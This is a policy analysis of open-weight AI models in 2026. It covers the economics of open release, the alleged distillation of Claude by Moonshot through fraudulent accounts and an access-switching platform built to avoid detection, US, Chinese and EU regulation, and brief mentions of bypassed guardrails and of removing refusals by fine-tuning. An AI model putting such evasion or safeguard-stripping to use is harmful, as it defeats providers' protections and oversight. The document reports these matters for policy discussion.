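Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, joined OpenAI in summer 2026 to lead a team working on its frontier policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Soon after Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI, and that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. He says that while he was in government, supporters of open weights lobbied him for a federal data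 centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

Interconnects, which favours open models, agrees with the claim about investment. It argues that strong open-weight models reduce what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also provide less money because they expect the laboratories to be worth less in the long run. Interconnects welcomes the resulting slowdown at the frontier because it would give people more time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring.

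In a reply to Ball titled *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) of the International Center for Law and Economics argues that cheap models make AI a commodity, which the state doesn't have to supply. Private companies and volunteers supply open-source software. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself. Free substitutes are little threat if customers value frontier models highly enough to keep paying for them, and if customers do switch, the frontier models weren't worth their price.

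This last argument does not account for how quickly a developer's revenue can fall. Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion to train and sells for 18 months. It earns $1.5 billion a month until a comparable open model appears, and $0.2 billion a month afterwards. With a six-month lead it earns $11.4 billion, which covers the cost. With a four-month lead it earns $8.8 billion, and a developer that expected this would not train it. Customers value the model just as much in both cases. Ball can therefore say both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights discourage investment in it, although a cheap closed rival would have the same effect.

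Stout's better argument is that somebody else might pay. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* reports that Ball objects to the comparison with Linux because frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center replies that the internet also needed enormous investment in cables and data centres, and that companies financed it by selling services on top of open protocols. thezvi doubts that this would be profitable at current levels of spending. A chip maker or cloud company might finance a $10 billion model that raised demand for its other products, but it would have to expect at least $10 billion in extra profit, and some of the new demand would go to its competitors.

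So far there is little sign that competition from open-weight models has left the leading developers short of money. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still spending huge sums in autumn 2026, when open-weight models already handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, though they might have spent even more without that competition. thezvi also notes that published weights help other developers catch up, so open release could slow the leaders while speeding up everyone behind them.

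Ball's prediction about the state is weaker, because governments can pay for computing time or shared data without becoming the only supplier of AI, much as they pay for research without running every laboratory. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) does argue that open-source AI will not deliver public goods unless public institutions step in, partly because the user feedback that developers need to improve a model stays with the many organisations that run their own copies.

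In 2024 Ball wrote that the United States would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI, but that frontier models might one day be too dangerous to publish. He now thinks that day is approaching but has not arrived.

### What distillation is, and what Moonshot is said to have done

Distillation makes it cheaper for competitors to catch up, so it can shorten the lead during which a developer earns back the cost of a frontier model. A developer distills a strong model by sending it many prompts and training its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

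In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Hamit's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted coding, reasoning and tool use.

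On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a more specific claim. He said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that China's embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House.

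Outsiders have found some evidence that K3 learned from Claude's answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 calls itself Claude. It also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text. Moonshot could have collected it through fraudulent accounts or from conversations that other people had posted online. The evidence also doesn't show that the text came from Fable. Some experts doubted that Fable could be K3's main source because Fable had been public for only about five weeks when K3 appeared.

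It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to K3's quality. Interconnects argues that it contributed relatively little, because K3 performs so well and Moonshot has published real improvements in model design. Ball agrees that distillation can't explain away K3's performance, even though he works for one of Moonshot's competitors. An American diplomatic cable from April, however, claims that distilled models in general match the originals on selected tests but not in full performance. That would fit the larger gaps that CAISI found on its private tests, but ordinary training towards public tests would fit them too.

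On the public evidence, Moonshot probably trained on some of Claude's output, directly or indirectly. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's account numbers, which come from its own records, and the White House's statement doesn't establish that Moonshot copied Fable. It is also unclear whether such copying would be theft. Fortune (2026) notes that the line between an attack and standard industry practice is blurred. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Kratsios drew the line at large-scale, covert distillation meant to steal proprietary technology, and that he called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

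Distillation is also a separate issue from open weights. Moonshot could have distilled Claude and kept K3 closed, and keeping Claude's weights private did not prevent the alleged copying. Stout concludes that closed developers should guard their APIs better, since they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. That is reasonable but harder than it sounds, because Anthropic's figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

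### Who earns from each position

If American companies couldn't use Chinese open-weight models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would face less price pressure. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes the threat that cheap Chinese models could turn leading American ones into expensive niche products. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, and it also has an interest in open weights through its purchase of Hugging Face, where most people download them. Meta and Mistral publish their own models. Microsoft earns money by hosting open models but is also a partner of OpenAI, so it can profit either way. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* notes that the closed developers missing from the July letter's first list would have gained most from a crackdown.

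Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that calls for slower AI development came at a suspicious time, just as Chinese models were undercutting American prices. She also believes the companies' safety concerns are real. People can sincerely hold a view they profit from, and some chose their employer because they already held that view. thezvi makes this point about Ball, whose post matched what he had said before joining OpenAI.

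A company's stake in a claim is a reason to doubt it when we can't check it. Nvidia's statements about who used its chips and Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts therefore deserve some caution. But the company's stake matters much less once other people have repeated the test. CAISI confirmed much of what Anthropic found about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and the confirmed findings would be just as worrying if Anthropic had published them purely to hurt a competitor.

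Commercial interests probably influence which questions companies study. A closed developer has good reason to pay for research into how attackers use published weights, and a chip maker has good reason to collect examples of defenders using them. Neither has much reason to measure how often its own preferred policy does harm, so governments and independent researchers will probably have to do that.

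## How has open release shaped United States policy?

By early December 2026, the United States still had no rule against publishing a model's weights. Two administrations had worried about the practice, and one had drafted restrictions, but neither imposed any. The government was stricter with closed models. In June 2026 its demands led Anthropic to withdraw two of them for almost three weeks, and in August officials told companies that the new safety tests would not cover open-weight models.

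### Four decisions before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on the largest new models, defined by the computing power used to train them. The order framed open weights as a security question by asking the Commerce Department to study them as a possible danger, but it did not restrict them. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor capabilities and harms and to act if the risk grew. The advice favored the public-benefit view, because the burden of proof fell on people who wanted restrictions and they could not yet meet it.

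The export rule of January 2025 treated the most advanced closed models as a security risk but exempted models with published weights. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export the closed models' weights to China or Russia. In most other countries, only companies from 18 allied states could store them, under strict security. Export law had long excluded published information, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would have protected very little.

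The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, calling it a burden on innovation. Seven Republican senators had warned that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes. According to the National Law Review, however, Commerce never removed the text. The worldwide control on closed weights was still in the regulations in July 2026, and the department could start enforcing it again without notice.

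In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan actively promoted open-weight models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan clearly favored the view that open weights are a public benefit. The administration also had a geopolitical motive, because it wanted any free models the world built on to be American.

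### The June suspension

The administration's stance changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic warned about its Mythos model's ability to find software flaws. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that an order of 2 June asked developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order created a voluntary programme and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq (2026). Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed something close to a licence on one company.

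On 12 June the department told Anthropic, in an unpublished letter, that it needed export licences before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable was essentially Mythos with guardrails for public use, and Anthropic had released it days earlier. The department was reacting to reports that people could get around the guardrails. Mondaq reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The company could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

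The Commerce Department let a small group of vetted users regain access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government never published the letters, so outsiders have to infer its reasoning from press reports and Anthropic.

OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved organisations at first, reportedly at the administration's request. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carries a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI used to make that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

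Officials adopted the security framing in June partly because it was easy to apply. They could control access to a closed model through a single company, and could reverse the decision if it proved mistaken. But the decision hurt users, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government because its teams had lost access. At the G7 summit that month, France's President Macron warned that American AI companies would themselves suffer if Washington could switch their models off overnight.

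The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it insisted on limits to military use, and in March a court blocked parts of that action. This hostility may have influenced the June letter. But the request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the government, suggests that the worry about hacking was real.

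Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in the middle of the same month. Commerce's testers at CAISI later found roughly the same fault in its safeguards that officials had complained of in Fable, but the department could not withdraw a model that was already public. GLM-5.2 was also considerably less capable than the two models Commerce did restrict, so an official who cared only about the size of the danger would have started with Anthropic anyway.

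### Four shelved ideas come back

Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July and soon overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that the model's success revived efforts to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and describes four ideas the administration considered and dropped in 2025. The descriptions in the middle column come from unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

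| Idea | How it would have worked | Nearest thing to happen by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce would list several Chinese AI laboratories as security risks | Commerce listed an Alibaba subsidiary over chips |
| Security advisory | The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office would warn about Chinese laboratories, which would discourage companies from using their models | Three agencies warned about Chinese copying of American models |
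| Liability for hosts | Companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Officials discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce would use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains against Chinese open models | The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems |

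Commerce's Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations that it considers a national security risk. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company goods or technology covered by American export controls, and licences are hard to get. The list restricts what a company can receive, so listing Moonshot would not in itself make it illegal to download Kimi. But Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access, and many companies would probably avoid a listed developer's models to be safe.

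There are two accounts of why these ideas failed in 2025. Axios' sources say that officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* relays a Reuters report, also from unnamed people, that a committee of several agencies had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. According to the report, the administration then held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Both accounts could be true, but the second has little to do with open weights, since the companies approved for blacklisting included CXMT, which makes memory chips.

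By July 2026, some officials who had opposed restrictions, such as White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and people who put national security first had gained influence.

### Lobbying on both sides

The White House chief of staff and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce spent weeks debating what to do, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Five current and former officials from government and industry told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The cloud ban would have gone further than the host-liability idea of 2025.

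The same Axios investigation reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. One source claims that leading laboratories or their allies bring the administration a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

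The companies' own statements don't quite match these reports. Amodei has said that Anthropic never advocated a ban. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Axios that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. OpenAI told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. None of these statements disproves the reports, because a company can seek restrictions without seeking a ban, and Brockman spoke only for himself. But the reports don't show exactly what the companies asked for.

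Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House and lock in their own market position. They developed a counter-argument in private messages and calls, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became its main public advocate. Nvidia also started an alliance for open security tools, and its membership grew from a handful to more than 230. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security added as an afterthought.

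In the same weeks, the administration settled on a public position that defended open models in general and directed its threats at distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies' copying amounted to theft. This allowed the government to threaten Moonshot without opposing the American companies that publish weights or run models released by others. It also moved the argument away from misuse, since a model trained without any copying could be just as useful to a criminal.

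The New York Times reports that the administration then turned to making American models more competitive. Encouragement alone would not achieve this because, as the Manhattan Institute points out, American companies publish weights voluntarily and irregularly, so developers who might build on their models can't plan around the next release. The institute adds that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

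### What officials told companies on 4 August

White House officials met privately with the leading AI companies on 4 August to explain the testing programme called for in the June order. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models were also excluded, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which Xinhua, China's state news agency, relays American press reports. The programme would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, which developers would voluntarily submit to the government before release. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

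The text may be narrower than these accounts. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text includes an instruction not to interpret anything in it as restricting open models "once they've been released". Officials could follow that instruction and still ask an American developer for early access to weights it plans to publish, when a test could affect the decision to release them. Outsiders can't check the wording because the White House chose not to publish the text. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

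In August, the administration favored the benefit framing, at least in public. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American open-source models. He also said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of completing the government's process. His argument against regulation applies equally to closed models, so it doesn't explain why officials treated open and closed models differently.

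The decision was a setback for Amodei, who wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, warned that the exemption could give Chinese developers a boost. The boost is probably small, because the tests are voluntary and can delay a closed model by about a month, a fraction of open-weight developers' lag behind closed ones.

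### Autumn: Chinese models and American chips

The government did more about Chinese AI in the autumn, but it still didn't restrict the publication of weights or private companies' use of them. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology out of their computer systems (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

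The order does not stop criminals from downloading DeepSeek, and other Chinese models were better at hacking by then. The order makes more sense as a precaution against a supplier that Beijing can influence, though its coverage was incomplete even for that purpose. Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

The White House had also issued Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, but it did little for either side of this dispute. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and starts work on a new legal definition. The order puts no duties on private parties. Six technology companies signed an accord the same day on internal controls and audits for frontier models, but it is voluntary.

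In November, officials discussed making American companies post on their websites which Chinese models they use. Three unnamed people described the plan to Reuters, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support. It would discourage companies from using Chinese models by embarrassing them, without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which the plan would affect, says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers.

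Two days after that report, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They did not establish that any of the three companies they examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, had suffered a cyberattack or leak through a Chinese model.

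The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Telecommunications equipment is physical and depends on updates from its maker, whereas a company can often replace one model with another quite easily. Replacement would be harder for Anysphere, which built its flagship coding model on a version of Kimi.

The chairmen found that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Their first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", calls for a national effort to produce one. Their report treats American open weights as a public benefit to promote and Chinese ones as a security risk to remove from sensitive places. This approach can reduce dependence on China, but it does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker can use either country's weights.

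The tougher measures targeted chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced American chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) describes the rule as a way to limit China's training of its best models. A week later the department added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. They were Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba, and Megaspeed and its affiliates. Megaspeed is a cloud company under investigation over chips that may have gone to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce will by default refuse any licence to supply the listed companies.

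Alibaba says Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, notes that Commerce cited a risk of diversion without detailing any violation by Apex.

Chip controls can slow a Chinese developer before it has trained a model, while the government still has something to withhold. They affect open and closed models equally. But the administration has been inconsistent even on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers by May. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, which both publish open-weight models. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China.

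### Bills in Congress

Congress had several relevant proposals before it in the last months of 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models and regularly publicise the risks of using models from adversary countries | Advanced in Congress on 1 September |
| Senate draft on AI safety | Give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
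| FRONTIER Act | Expand reports of safety incidents, and require disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | One of its two authors was rewriting it in November |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts | Restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them | Set to join the annual defence bill in December |

Like the House investigation, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act promotes American open-weight models and warns about Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls this a double standard. The bill's sponsor, Republican Gabe Evans, says that models from foreign adversaries pose growing risks to national security and the economy. The bill would inform companies about those models but, as far as the published summaries show, would not stop companies from using them.

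The Senate draft could matter more to American developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to stop releases, which the government would have to use before publication in the case of open weights. If the final bill covered open models, the government could stop Meta or OpenAI from publishing one, but not Moonshot.

The chip bills had the best prospects. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people, that the last senator whose approval the bills needed gave it on 3 December. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Proposals that do not become law before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers. Incoming Democrats have promised more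 oversight of AI companies, which could revive interest in mandatory testing, but they have not agreed on an approach to open weights.

### Why closed models and not open ones?

Limited enforceability explains the June decision well. Commerce could make Anthropic act within hours because the company held the only authorised copies of its models. It had no comparable control over Moonshot, and the testing programme relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the American government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Moonshot had also published K3's weights eight days before the August meeting, so by then a pre-release test could not have made any difference.

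But this explanation covers only foreign models. Officials can reach American developers of open weights as easily as they can reach Anthropic, provided they do so before publication. They can also reach the American cloud companies that host Chinese models and the businesses that use them. The government considered measures aimed at these companies in 2025 and again in July 2026, but chose not to adopt them. Those measures would have missed people who run a model on their own machines, but would have greatly reduced the use of Chinese models in American business.

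The timing of the exemption is consistent with industry pressure having influenced the decision. Officials were debating a ban when the companies' letter appeared on 24 July, and 11 days later they told the laboratories about the exemption. The New York Times' sources, some of them from the industry, say that the outcry changed the administration's course. But officials had already shelved similar restrictions in 2025, before that campaign began, and the Action Plan had promoted open weights a year before the letter. The lobbying probably did more to help officials who already opposed restrictions than to persuade those who supported them.

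Nvidia's experience with chips also shows that a powerful company does not always win. In 2025 it led a successful campaign, with White House support, to keep a similar chip measure out of the defence bill. In November 2026 Huang resigned for 11 days after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and by early December congressional leaders had accepted three chip bills. No official was reported to have revived the idea of a general ban on open weights during this period. If Nvidia's influence had been the main thing protecting open weights, their opponents would have had a good opportunity in November. But a few weeks is a short time to judge, and other large companies were still defending open models.

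The third explanation is that officials believed open weights do more good than harm. It has the longest record behind it, since a Democratic administration issued the exemption of January 2025 and a Republican one issued the Action Plan. Cairncross and Kratsios have both defended open models under their own names. That belief is a good reason not to ban open models, but a weak reason to leave them out of voluntary tests. A test of up to 30 days would be a small burden on an American developer, and it would be more useful for weights that nobody can recall than for a service that its owner can switch off. The government has not published any assessment of the benefits and harms it weighed in August.

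Officials may also have exempted open-weight models because they were not yet the most dangerous. K3 was still far behind the leading American models at hacking, which fits Xinhua's report that a jump in capability could bring open models under review. But a capability threshold alone would have excluded the weaker models without mentioning openness. It would also have covered any American open-weight model that later exceeded it.

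Relations with Beijing probably explain some of the restraint towards Chinese companies. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, and most of the tougher steps came after it. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List between October 2025 and the November listings. But the Megaspeed scandal could explain the timing of those listings equally well, and diplomacy gives no reason to exempt American open models.

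On this evidence, the best explanation for the government's action against Anthropic in June is that it could enforce it. The best explanation for its sparing Chinese models, which it could have restricted at home, is a mixture of lobbying, diplomacy and belief in the benefits of open release. The exemption for American open-weight models is the hardest of these decisions to attribute to a lack of power. A better test of the administration's motives would come if an American company wanted to publish the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5. Officials could stop that release as easily as they stopped Anthropic's, but only if they acted before the company published.

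## How have China, the European Union and others chosen?

Most developers of capable open-weight models are in China, so the Chinese government could stop more open releases before publication than the American government. Until 2026 China mostly encouraged these developers to publish. In October it proposed a licence for releasing the most advanced models, but promised to grant it automatically. The European Union exempts open models from some duties unless their training exceeds a certain size. Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate, so their main choice is whose models to depend on.

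### Why China backed open weights

American export controls leave Chinese laboratories short of chips, and leading Chinese founders think the shortage puts the country about two years behind the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response. Laboratories that publish can build on each other's work instead of using scarce computing time to repeat the same experiments. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware by running capable models on it, without asking a developer for access.

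Wide use brings further benefits. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) adds two motives: gaining prestige and influence abroad, and reducing the revenue of American laboratories.

Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their model weights even without state support, so the state's role is easy to overstate. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support played a substantial role in Chinese success but was not the only cause, and that this support was not guaranteed to continue.

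### What a developer must do before release

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The provider of a chatbot that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 government technical standard, providers should check a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse.

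These tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and they reveal little about whether a model would help someone attack a hospital. The rules also exclude developers who offer no service to the Chinese public, so uploading weights to a foreign website does not clearly trigger them. The big laboratories also offer chatbots to the Chinese public, so their models usually go through the process anyway. But a foreign user can then retrain the published model to remove its refusals.

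China's government had the power to block open releases before 2026 but did not use it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* infers that officials did not consider the security risks serious enough to do so.

### The licence proposed in October

In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026).

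According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the draft would prohibit the export of six of these technologies and require a licence for the other 17. The licensed group includes the weights, source code and design of any large model that meets one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates which models they would catch:

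| Test in the draft | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations in training | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the world's top ten | Potentially many, since the ranking can concern performance, safety, training efficiency or amount of use |

The draft restricts open release less than most other transfers. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, and publishing a covered model would qualify for an automatic licence. In the ministry's replies to journalists, collected in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson said that companies could basically proceed with such exports as soon as they reported them. Selling access through an API would not require a licence for the model.

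But a government that issues automatic licences can stop issuing them. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* points out that Beijing left API access unrestricted, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese provider, but required a licence to transfer weights, which give those users control. Automatic licences also wouldn't cover prohibited technologies, such as AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence if it met the draft's technical limits. That could affect Z.ai, which trained GLM-5.3 to help find such flaws.

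The ministry justifies the controls by the danger of misuse, but that does not explain why they also cover chip designs and large computing clusters, which are valuable to competitors but of little use to criminals. ChinaTalk therefore separates controls that mainly protect intellectual property from those that protect state security, and puts frontier models in the first group. It quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treated the two aims as connected. A Chinese official can thus restrict open weights on security grounds without believing that anyone would misuse them.

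Only a requirement to register exports in advance took effect in October. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and then completed their open releases and foreign licensing, according to a state broadcaster's account quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rest as a proposal. CNAS's October article "A Closing Door on Open Weights?" called the draft a sign of a "potential shift". "Potential" seems right, since officials have built a way to close access but there are no reports that they have used it against an open release.

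### What the companies did

Alibaba has stopped releasing weights for some of its models. It kept its best model private in the spring, apparently for business reasons, and released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights in the autumn. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that in November, Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release.

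Ding and Anderson connect these changes with the draft controls, but the companies had other reasons to be careful. The security firm CrowdStrike had said in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that people would soon be able to do real harm with models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* also relays an argument made in April that laboratories would be unable to keep paying for expensive models and giving them away.

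It is unclear how much the reductions protect anyone, since a skilled user might restore the lost abilities by fine-tuning.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that people began predicting an end to China's open-weight releases soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases continued.

### What Europe lifts from open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose AI model in Europe. If the developer publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, the Act lifts three of them:

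- keeping technical documentation for the regulators
- giving documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

An open developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The licence has to let people use, change and pass on the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users does not qualify.

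The exemption reflects the public-benefit framing. The Act's preamble says that open models support research and innovation, and that publishing them is a form of transparency. But that argument only justifies lifting paperwork duties. Publishing a model's weights doesn't show that its developer has looked for serious dangers, so the exemption excludes models that pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The preamble also recognises that protective measures may be harder to apply after an open model is released, which is the irreversibility argument in the security case.

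### Just below and just above the line

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly 6 × weights × training tokens, because processing each token takes about two calculations per weight and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about four.

Suppose Alder, the invented model from earlier, has 100 billion weights. Its developer, a foreign company, can train it on either 16 trillion or 17 trillion tokens.

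| | 16 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in training | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Required | Required |
| Technical documentation and EU representative | Exempt | Required |
| Notice to the Commission | Not required | Within two weeks |
| Testing for systemic risks, and reducing them | Not required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents, and protection against theft | Not required | Required |

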